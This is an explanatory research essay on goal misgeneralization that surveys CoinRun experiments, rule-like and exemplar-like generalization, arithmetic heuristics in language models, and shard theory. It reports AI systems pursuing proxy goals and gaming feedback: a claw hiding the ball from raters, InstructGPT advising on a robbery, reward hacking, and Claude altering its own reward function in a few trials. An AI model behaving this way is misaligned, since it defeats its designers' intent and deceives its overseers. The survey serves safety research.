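# Rule-like and case-like learned goals, and what each implies for predicting goal misgeneralization

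## What goal misgeneralization is and why the form of a learned goal matters

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system, in situations unlike those of its training, still acts competently but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The unintended goal earned high reward during training because it led to much the same behaviour there as the intended goal. Researchers first demonstrated this failure in 2021 and 2022, mostly with small agents playing simple video games. Their experiments left open what form such a learned goal takes. The agent may have learned something like a rule, a short criterion that determines its behaviour in many situations, or a large stock of separate responses, each tied to situations resembling the ones that produced it. An observer who sees only the training levels cannot tell which the agent learned, and the two possibilities lead to different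 predictions about how it will behave elsewhere.

A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Reward is the number that a training process uses to score that behaviour, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers of language models begin with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples or rewards. Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after pre-training. Situations unlike those in training are off-distribution.

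### Wrong goals, lost skills and faulty rewards

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the definition that much later work cites. An agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes its goal if, after its environment changes, it scores low on R because it still acts capably while appearing to optimize some other reward R′. This can happen only if the training environment is varied enough to produce robust skills, since otherwise agents tend to memorize action sequences that fail at the first change. There must also be some proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but stops doing so later.

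In a capability failure, the more familiar way to go wrong off-distribution, the agent's skills stop working. In the conference slides for the same work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this by changing the contrast of the agent's view, which corrupts what the agent observes. The distinction matters because an incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states. The remedies also differ. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should reduce the system's capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the system plan more effectively toward the wrong outcome.

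To make "goal-directed" precise, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function from a list, the other as a "device", a fixed table from observations to actions. Averaging over the reward functions gives the path a probability p_agt(τ), and averaging over the devices gives p_dev(τ). By their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. As hoped, the test in a small gridworld rated paths to the goal's former location as agent-like with probability 0.9999, and paths imitating a policy that had memorized a single route with probability 0.0674. However, the researchers constructed these paths themselves rather than collecting them from a trained network. They ran the test only in the gridworld, and they concede that the computation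 quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The definition also does not specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a broader definition that applies to any learning system. Under their definition, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform that task well. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability.

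They also distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the designers' reward is itself faulty. Ngo and colleagues recount a standard example in which human raters were supposed to reward a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and the raters rewarded it because it looked like a grasp. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct on every training case, but the cases are too alike to single out one goal.

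In practice, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralization from the effects of faulty feedback. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that it saw few harmful questions in fine-tuning and generalized "give an informative answer" to them. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

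### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the platform game CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles, some of them moving, in between. Only the coin gives reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

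Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random accessible places. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early report of the experiment on the web forum LessWrong, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) suggested that training had favoured this policy because moving as far right as possible is so simple in terms of actions.

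Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents miss it far less often, and more randomization helped further. A commenter on the 2021 report read its chart as showing that failures fell by a factor of three. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, but varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained only with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in it.

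It is harder to tell how thoroughly the original agent disregards the coin than the videos suggest, because anything that runs through a level will hit the coin fairly often by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that ignored the screen and cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show it jumping forever against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Their paper advertises a proprietary remedy, so it should be read with some care, but the comparison with the script is simple and useful. Other estimates of how much the coin affects the agent's behavior differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues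 found that even the agent that had never seen a moved coin missed it less often than a policy that could not see the coin at all. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible to their own agent and saw nearly identical rewards.

If the agent's goal was not the coin, it could have been one of several other things, such as reaching the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The same training run had produced two different proxies, "move right" in the part of the network that chooses actions and "be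 at the wall" in the critic.

The same researchers found related failures in other games. Agents that had always found a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In this game, varying the cheese's position around the corner during training did not stop agents from using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then offered a yellow gem and a red line, chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), matching the original object's colour rather than its shape. Agents rewarded for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half of the keys were useless.

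### An obedient follower and a needless question

Shah and colleagues added cases from quite different systems. In one, an agent in a simulated 3D world must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it just as closely and was penalized repeatedly, scoring far below a policy that moves at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had evidence throughout that something was wrong. Nobody designed the agent to fail this way, which makes it better evidence than most of the early examples.

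Shah and colleagues' language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown in an expression such as x + y − 3, then evaluates it. The prompt also stated that the computer asks for the values of any unknown variables. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. The model asked the right number of questions for new expressions with one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and, once told, answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once before answering.

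### Two descriptions of one agent

The rule "query the user at least once" fits the model's behavior. An equally good explanation is that every worked dialogue had a question straight after the expression, and the model continued a similar-looking prompt in a similar way. CoinRun has the same ambiguity. On one description, the agent has a single goal, to reach the right-hand end, and it jumps and dodges to get there. On another, it has many local habits, which include pressing right on open ground, jumping at a gap or a wall, and holding back when a monster is close. None of these habits refers to the end of the level, but together they carry the agent there because every training level runs from left to right.

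Several details in the experiments favour the view that the agent learned a set of habits rather than a single goal. The blind script of Armstrong and colleagues has no destination and collects nearly as many coins as the trained agent, although collecting coins is not the same as completing levels. *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 article by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, reports that editing a CoinRun agent's weights by hand can blind it to particular hazards without changing the rest of its behaviour. jbkjr and Langosco ran the same published model on levels with the coin moved, and it too went past the coin. A set of habits would explain why the agent's responses to different hazards can be removed separately, but an agent with a single goal and several hazard detectors would probably respond to the edits in the same way.

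The behaviour of the key-collecting agents is more suggestive. Langosco and colleagues report that an agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent already had those keys, so a learned response to the sight of a key explains this behaviour more easily than a goal of possessing keys.

The replication by Shah and colleagues suggests the opposite. Training with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to fetch coins from anywhere, as one would expect if they had learned the short criterion "get the coin". Someone who favors habits as the explanation can reply that a coin on a platform looks much the same wherever the platform is, so a response to seeing it would also carry over.

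The available formal tools don't settle which description is right either. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a definition of intention to CoinRun: if the agent keeps heading for the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, then getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. That rules out the coin but doesn't decide between the two descriptions. The result of comparing agents with devices would depend on which descriptions one lists under each, since "press right, and jump at obstacles" is itself a short table from observations to actions. Some systems can be inspected directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy in the form of a decision tree, whose rules a person can read, and the rules show that it has solved one fixed layout without learning to head for the goal in general. The CoinRun agents are neural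 networks, which are harder to read.

We could distinguish the descriptions by testing the agent on a level where they predict different behavior. Suppose a wall too high to jump blocks the direct way right, and the only route over it starts from a staircase some distance back to the left. The ground, steps and walls are familiar from training, and only their arrangement is new. An agent with the goal of reaching the right-hand end, and enough skill, would turn round, climb the stairs and cross over, while an agent acting only from habit would stay at the wall and jump.

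The experiment would need a control, because an agent stuck at the wall might just be bad at walking left, which is a capability failure. CoinRun does let the character move left, but *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), which used recordings of expert play, notes that this action was probably rarer than others. The tuning criterion of Shah and colleagues suggests briefly retraining a copy of the agent with reward for going left, to see whether it learns at once. An intermediate possibility is that the agent learned a bare rule, "move right", with no destination, which would also leave it at the wall on this level. A successful detour would therefore be more informative than a failure, because a tendency to move right would not make the agent go left. The published CoinRun tests moved the coin or opened the end wall, but none closed the direct route.

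The form of a learned goal matters beyond one video game because it affects how we can predict an agent's behavior. Someone who knows that an agent aims for the right-hand end of a level can predict its actions in a new level by working out which ones lead there. If the agent runs on habits, the forecaster needs to know which training situations the new one resembles and what the agent did in those, and has little to go on if it resembles none of them. A wrong rule can lead the agent to use all its abilities in pursuit of the wrong goal wherever the rule applies, while a wrong habit does harm in the situations that trigger it.

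Shah and colleagues say their framework does not predict whether training will yield the intended goal or the unintended one, only that both can occur. They designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are a poor guide to how common it is. More recent work, such as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), addresses the problem of predicting off-distribution behaviour from how developers trained the agent. Any such prediction depends on an assumption about what the agent learned, and in CoinRun both a single goal and a set of habits fit the behaviour seen so far. Which description, if either, justifies predictions about situations that nobody has tested?

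## How a rule-like goal can be told from a case-like one

The difference between a rule and a stock of cases is easiest to see in arithmetic, where a system can reach the right answer with either an algorithm, which computes it from the numbers, or a lookup table, which pairs each problem with its answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates the contrast with addition modulo a prime number p, which works like addition on a clock face with p hours. The full table has p² entries, while the algorithm is a single operation that covers all of them. If p = 5, a network that has stored three of the 25 sums and a network that has learned the operation will give the same answers on those three. On an unfamiliar sum such as 2 + 4, the second network will answer 1, while the first has no coherent way to answer.

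As Yetman points out in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, so we can't tell from success on familiar problems whether a system looks up answers or computes them. Unfamiliar problems are more informative because a table may not cover them. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

### Arithmetic with a bag of heuristics

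Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models use neither method in its pure form. They tested four models, including Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced each component's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the model's answer changed. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

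Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond to even operands, or to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number. Their small contributions add up to favour 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single neuron computes the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

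To check that the model relies on the heuristics, they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and generally by less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because several types of heuristic cover each problem. The problems that the intact model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but their matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Someone with a complete list of the heuristics, but no measure of their strengths, therefore could not have predicted which problems the model would miss.

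Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to an algorithm in two of the same models and a later version of Llama. On their account, a model represents a number by its position on a straight line and on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds by rotating around the circles. On the circle with period 10, a turn of seven tenths followed by a turn of eight tenths ends at five tenths, which gives the last digit of 7 + 8. Removing the dimensions that encode these positions from the network's internal state hurt performance about as much as removing the whole state. However, GPT-J, the model they analysed most closely, answered only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 correctly, so it implements the algorithm loosely at best.

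Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. When they gave a model 347 + 231 but replaced the activity of its units group with that from 261 + 512, the model answered 573 instead of 578. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed the answer exactly as intended in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

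These accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to even results can also be described as reading the circle with period 2, and Kantamneni and Tegmark modeled individual neurons in terms of their circles. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also explains a model's answers by a combination of heuristics, and acknowledges that this account does not uniquely identify the mechanism.

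The same ambiguity arises in board games. Yetman argues against the lookup-table view by citing a network that learned Othello from game transcripts. Even when its training data lacked a quarter of the game tree, it made legal moves 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. But Nikankin and colleagues cite later work that traces this network's skill to many separate heuristics. Ruling out a lookup table therefore doesn't show that a network follows a single rule.

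### From sums to goals

In arithmetic, an outside standard marks each answer right or wrong, so researchers can learn something about the mechanism from the pattern of errors. Learned goals have no such standard. The designers' intention defines what the agent should do, not what it has learned. In CoinRun, running past the coin is an error under the rule "get the coin" but follows the rule "go right" perfectly.

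A goal counts as rule-like only if the criterion behind the behaviour is short and uses few features, and as case-like if the agent relies on separate responses tied to its training situations. The definition has to limit the rule's length because a sufficiently complicated rule fits any behaviour, so finding a rule that fits doesn't distinguish the two. For example, "Fetch the coin if the background is green, and otherwise run right" is a rule, but adding enough clauses turns it into a list of cases.

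A single success or failure can't show whether a learned goal is rule-like or case-like. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school on the way home and has never driven there from her workplace. If she arrives with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right at every junction out of habit. In the last case her driving conforms to a rule that she does not represent. If she fails, she may still have had a perfect map and been stopped by roadworks. Yetman concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish the mechanism and that researchers have to look inside the system. For forecasting, though, the mechanism matters less than how behaviour changes with the situation, which researchers can measure using well-designed variations.

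### Rules and exemplars in psychology

Psychologists have worked for decades on a version of this problem, inferring from behaviour how people extend what they have learned. In rule theories, a person sorts a new object by the smallest set of features that separates the categories. In exemplar theories, the person sorts it by its overall similarity to remembered members of each category.

The experiments that separate these theories keep the rule the same but test people outside the range they practised on. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes one by Casale and colleagues from 2012. Suppose people learn to press one button for short, steep lines and another for long, shallow ones, and then see lines that are even shorter and steeper, or even longer and shallower. People extended the category boundary to the new range when they could state the rule in words,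 which is usually possible when a single feature decides the category. They failed to extend it when the category depended on a combination of features that is hard to put into words. Other researchers found the same failure in macaques and pigeons.

Taylor and colleagues collaborated to decide whether people generalize from summaries they form in advance or from separate memories they combine when needed. They agreed in the end that both probably occur. They also warn that a correct response to something new does not show which process produced it.

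Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, drew on this tradition to design a protocol for machines. In their example, green objects are called "daxes" and purple ones "feps", regardless of shape. Learners train in one of three conditions and then classify a green circle, which none of them has seen.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
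|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | depends on which feature it favours | depends on which feature it favours |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | undecided |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers. In the zero-shot condition, the circle is a new shape, so only colour can predict the name. The partial-exposure condition separates the two kinds of learner by adding a purple diamond that is a fep. Feps now include both a diamond and a circle, so a rule learner ignores shape and calls the green circle a "dax". The purple diamond makes no difference to an exemplar learner because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green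 circle, which still matches one dax in colour and one fep in shape.

Dasgupta and colleagues derive two scores from this. Let A_CC, A_ZS and A_PE be the proportion of test items that a learner classifies correctly after training in the cue-conflict, zero-shot and partial-exposure conditions. Then

feature bias = A_CC − 0.5

exemplar bias = A_ZS − A_PE

Feature bias is a learner's tendency to rely on one feature rather than another when both predict the outcome. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and positive values mean the learner favours the feature that determines the category. Exemplar bias is the tendency to judge new cases by overall similarity to training cases rather than by a minimal rule. A perfect rule learner scores 0 on this measure. An exemplar learner with no feature bias would score about 0.5, because it would be right every time in the zero-shot condition and half the time after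 partial exposure.

### What the protocol found

The researchers first tried the protocol on points in a plane, where the two coordinates stand for colour and shape and are equally easy to learn. A linear model, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an exemplar bias of zero. The bias appeared when they gave the model the product of the two coordinates as an extra feature, and disappeared when they added a penalty that drives unneeded weights to zero. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training points, had a high exemplar bias, which rose as the researchers shortened the distance over which two points count as similar. Neural networks fell between the linear model and the Gaussian processes. Wider networks were more exemplar-based than narrow ones, up to a point.

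The next task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". A small recurrent network classified 84% of the test reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% after partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. That figure partly reflects the network's reliance on the word "film", because an undecided learner would have got about 50% after partial exposure rather than 30.1%. The cue-conflict condition confirms this reliance, with 19.7% correct and a feature bias of −0.3.

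Photographs of faces provide better evidence on this point, because Dasgupta and colleagues tested six pairs of features there. Exemplar bias varied with feature bias but not with network size, and some of it remained even when neither feature was easier to learn than the other. In one comparison, networks had to recognise blond men as male without having seen any in training. They got 75% right if the training data contained no blond people, and 60% if it included blond women. The photographs of blond women are consistent with the boundary that the networks would otherwise have learned, so adding them would not have made a rule learner less accurate.

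One objection is that the networks merely pick up a correlation that partial exposure creates between the irrelevant feature and the category. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that other training mixtures with the same correlation (0.58) led to much better performance on the test. But by their formula, any other mixture with that correlation must include some examples of the combination that the test is supposed to withhold, and those examples could account for much of the improvement.

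### The test applied to CoinRun

Dasgupta and colleagues studied classifiers, and the following application to goals is not theirs. The coin corresponds to colour, location to shape, and reward to the category name. Ordinary CoinRun training is then the cue-conflict condition, because a coin at the right-hand end brings reward, and places elsewhere, which have no coin, bring none. When the agent later ran past coins that the researchers had moved, it showed a feature bias toward location, but this behaviour does not measure its exemplar bias.

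Partial exposure would add levels that have no coin at the right-hand end and give no reward there. The test then places the coin somewhere else. A rule learner goes to the coin, because the added levels have shown that location alone does not bring reward. A pure exemplar learner is undecided, because the test situation shares the coin with the rewarded cases and the location with the unrewarded ones. It shares neither with the added empty right-hand ends. Such an agent might fetch the coin on some levels and run past it on others, depending on what else the level resembles.

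The published attempts to correct the agent varied the coin's position in training, which gave the agent direct experience of coins elsewhere. Learners with either kind of goal should improve after that, so these attempts do not show whether the agent's goal was rule-like or case-like.

Training corrects a classifier whenever it gives a wrong name, but in a real experiment it would not correct an agent for running to an empty right-hand end, because no other behaviour on that level would have earned more reward. Researchers would need to add a small penalty for arriving there on the added levels. Or they could read the result from the critic's reward estimates, since training does correct the critic when it predicts a reward at an empty wall.

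The zero-shot condition is also hard to set up, because an agent passes through many places without a coin on its way to any coin. Very short levels with only the right-hand end might work, but an agent trained on them may lack the skills to reach a coin anywhere else.

Even if the agent ran past the coin, that would not prove that it learns from exemplars. The rule "go to the right-hand end if there is a coin there" also fits all the training levels, though it is longer than "get the coin". The linear model that had the product of both coordinates as a feature could learn such a combination, and it also scored as exemplar-based. The protocol measures how many features a learner uses on a new case, and a rule with two conditions falls between a rule with one condition and a comparison across all features.

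### What each kind of goal predicts

The following predictions come from the definitions, taken at their extremes.

| | Rule-like goal | Case-like goal |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across contexts | Behaviour stays the same when only irrelevant features change | Behaviour shifts with setting, wording or other features that happened to accompany training |
| Conflicts between values | The agent settles similar conflicts in the same way, by a fixed priority or rate of exchange | The response that the situation triggers more strongly prevails, so a change of setting can reverse the outcome |
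| Sharpness of failures | No visible failure until the learned criterion and the intended goal diverge, then competent failure wherever they do | Scattered failures that become more frequent as situations grow less like the training cases |
| Number of tests needed | Few, if the tester can guess the relevant features | Many, roughly one for each kind of situation |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Suppose a situation has ten features, each present or absent, and the agent's choice between two actions depends on exactly one of them. There are 20 candidate rules, since each feature could favour either action. Five well-chosen tests are enough to find the right one, because each result can eliminate about half of the remaining candidates. An agent that responds independently to every combination of features would require 1,024 tests. The calculation assumes that the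 relevant feature is on the tester's list and that the agent doesn't behave randomly. If the feature is missing from the list, all five results can fit a rule that is wrong.

Another check is to retrain the network and compare the copies' predictions. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a network from different random starting points on images with random labels, so the copies could succeed only by memorizing. Their predictions agreed on the training images. On new images, their predictions diverged during training while each copy grew more confident. Copies trained on the true labels made similar predictions on new images.

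Comparing separately trained copies of an agent in new situations could therefore help to show whether they have learned something general. But agreement would not prove that they had learned a rule, because copies that judged similarity in the same way would also agree. The disagreement that Attri and Guth found also makes case-like agents harder to predict. If every memorizing network had given each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in training, by some shared measure of similarity, the copies would have agreed. To predict a case-like agent from the training situation that a new one most resembles, a forecaster therefore has to know how that particular agent judges similarity.

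### A difference of degree

One objection to the distinction is that a case-like goal can produce the same behavior as a rule-like one. An agent might judge each level by its similarity to past levels, but with the presence of a coin as the only feature that counts. It would go to coins everywhere, just as an agent with the rule "get the coin" would. Similarly, in the experiments with Gaussian processes, exemplar bias was lowest when even distant points counted as similar. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this point and, following the psychologist Pothos, treat rules and exemplars as ends of a continuum in the number of features a learner uses.

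Tables can have abstract entries. Yetman discusses "fuzzy" tables that group inputs with shared features, such as a translator that has never seen "kitty" but groups it with "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters. The shared features can also be less superficial than spelling. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core set of heuristic neurons that the models used for all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the success to the failure corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors. The copied activity comes from late layers and may already contain the answer, so these corrections are only modest evidence about how the model computes it. Still, the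 overlap suggests that a patchwork of heuristics can respond to quantities regardless of how the problem is written.

School addition also mixes rules and cases. A child memorizes a table of 100 single-digit sums and applies it column by column, which is enough to add any of the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. The separate digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found could work similarly.

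A network can also use general computation to recall memorized cases. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorized some incorrect answers in their training data, and found that the models recalled those answers using the same mechanisms that compute correct ones. When the memorization failed, the model gave the correct answer. A goal might similarly combine a general criterion with memorized exceptions that rely on it. An agent with such a goal would look case-like near the exceptions and rule-like elsewhere.

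The distinction is still useful without a sharp division, because the ends of the scale are far apart. But an agent is rule-like only in relation to particular features. In the experiments with photographs, the same kinds of network had very different exemplar biases for different pairs of features. An agent could fetch coins wherever they are but ignore them when the background changes colour. A forecaster would have to repeat the measurement for each feature likely to differ between training and use.

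## The view that learned values are many context-triggered responses

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how an agent acquires many separate responses and which one prevails when several apply. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has built and particular contexts activate. On this view, a person's values are a large collection of shards, and reinforcement learning should give a network something similar.

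### From a taste of juice to a plan

"The Shard Theory of Human Values", the central essay on this view, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, makes three assumptions about the brain. First, most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random at the local level, so learning rather than the genome determines what they do in detail. Second, the brain constantly learns to predict its own sensory input, which gives it a model of the world. Third, it does reinforcement learning, in which simple inborn circuits trigger reward for things such as the taste of sugar.

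Local randomness would limit what genes can do directly. To hardwire a fear of death, they would have to connect a fear circuit to the neurons that represent death. But people learn the concept of death from experience, and different neurons probably represent it in different people. Turner infers that the genome cannot attach values to learned concepts one by one, and that values have to develop from the crude rewards it can supply.

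The main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers reward, and the reward triggers credit assignment, which identifies the preceding thoughts and movements that contributed to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. If the baby had just grabbed a pouch in front of it, it learns the narrow response of grabbing a pouch when one is within reach.

On another day the pouch is out of reach or out of sight, and the baby gets juice only if it turns around or crawls. Reward strengthens these movements too, in the situations where they worked, so more and more situations trigger some step toward juice. Meanwhile, predictive learning gives the child a concept of a juice pouch and some idea of where to find one. Once the child can plan, thinking of juice at the right moment leads to plans that end with juice, and credit assignment strengthens that thought as well. The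 juice shard can then trigger a search of the kitchen.

By this stage the shard concerns juice itself, as the child's model of the world represents it, rather than the taste or the reward. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose 2022 summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, applies the same steps to a friend's smile. The smile brings reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Eventually the person has a friendship shard.

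A mature shard is therefore more than a habit like jumping at a gap. The child can reach the fridge by a route she has never taken. If a CoinRun agent had a shard for the right-hand end of the level and could plan, it would turn back to the staircase and climb over the wall, just as an agent with a single goal would. Changing whatever activates the shard would better distinguish the two agents. A child who hunts for juice at home may never think of it at the swimming pool. Shard theory describes goals as case-like in when they operate, but an active shard can follow a short criterion.

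### How shards compete

Several shards are often active at once. Pope and Turner compare the way they settle on a plan to bidding: each active shard raises the chances of the kinds of plan that earlier reinforcement linked to it, and may lower the chances of others. They give no formula, but a simple version would score a plan p in context c as

S(p, c) = Σᵢ aᵢ(c) · vᵢ(p)

where aᵢ(c) is how strongly the context activates shard i, and vᵢ(p) is how much that shard favours the plan. Suppose a girl is thinking of taking her brother's juice, and that leaving it alone scores zero. Her juice shard favours taking it with a strength of 3, and a shard for her parents' approval opposes it with a strength of 2. If both activations are 1, the total is 1 and she takes the juice. If a parent walks in and the activation of the approval shard doubles, the total is −1 and she leaves it.

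Shard theory's distinctive claim is that the activations change with context. If they never changed, the sum would be one fixed set of priorities, and a short enough set would be a rule-like goal.

Some animals choose between actions in a similar way. In the brain of the lamprey, an eel-like fish, separate regions each drive one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing. A structure called the striatum lets through the behaviour with the strongest signal. This is simpler than adding up support for a plan, but separate influences still compete for control of one body.

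Shards can also affect which contexts arise. Someone who wants to stay healthy may walk home by a route that avoids the candy store, so the desire for candy never becomes active. If far-sighted shards like this gain control, the collection may merge into fewer, broader values.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, which suggests that a capable agent will want reward itself. Turner argues against this in "Reward is not the optimization target", one of the essays by Pope and colleagues. He is mainly concerned with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly after it acts. In their simplest form, the change to the network's weights θ is

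Δθ = α R ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, R is the reward that follows, and α is the step size. A positive reward makes the action more likely in that situation, and also in similar ones because the policy uses the same weights for them. R only scales the update, and the agent need not observe or represent it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern trash and bins, so the update strengthens those. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it still has no motive to press the button, because its training never strengthened thoughts about getting reward. A robot that plans well even has a reason not to press it, because doing so would gradually make the robot care about buttons, and less trash would reach the bin.

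Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably take reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. Selecting for high reward need not produce such agents, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours approaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success, but people do not pursue that as their overriding aim.

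Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries every option often enough. Turner argues that realistic agents do not explore this way. If people did, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would inevitably travel across the world to get it.

Direct access to reward can still create a desire for it. In a classic experiment, rats that could stimulate a reward area of their own brains by pressing a lever did so to exhaustion, ignoring food and water. Turner's account allows for this, because reward strengthens whatever behavior comes just before it, including pressing a lever. He recommends keeping a reward button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing the button would do.

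Other learning algorithms may produce agents that do pursue reward. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* says that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments. An agent that picks actions by comparing the future rewards it expects does choose for the sake of reward, or at least its estimate of reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real systems resemble it.

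Language models undermine one of Turner's original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would learn to care about things like trash before it had any concept of reward, so reward would come too late to be its main motive. But a language model has already read about reward in pre-training. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdraws the argument and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still maintains that most "reward hacking" is specification gaming, such as writing a program that just returns the answers its tests expect. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude toward altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

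Commenters on Turner's reassessment disagree about how much the distinction matters. One thinks that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has several shards, one of which is "wanting" to solve the task in certain coding contexts, and that this aim is closer to reward than to what users intend. Another finds literal reward-seeking plausible because people become addicted to drugs.

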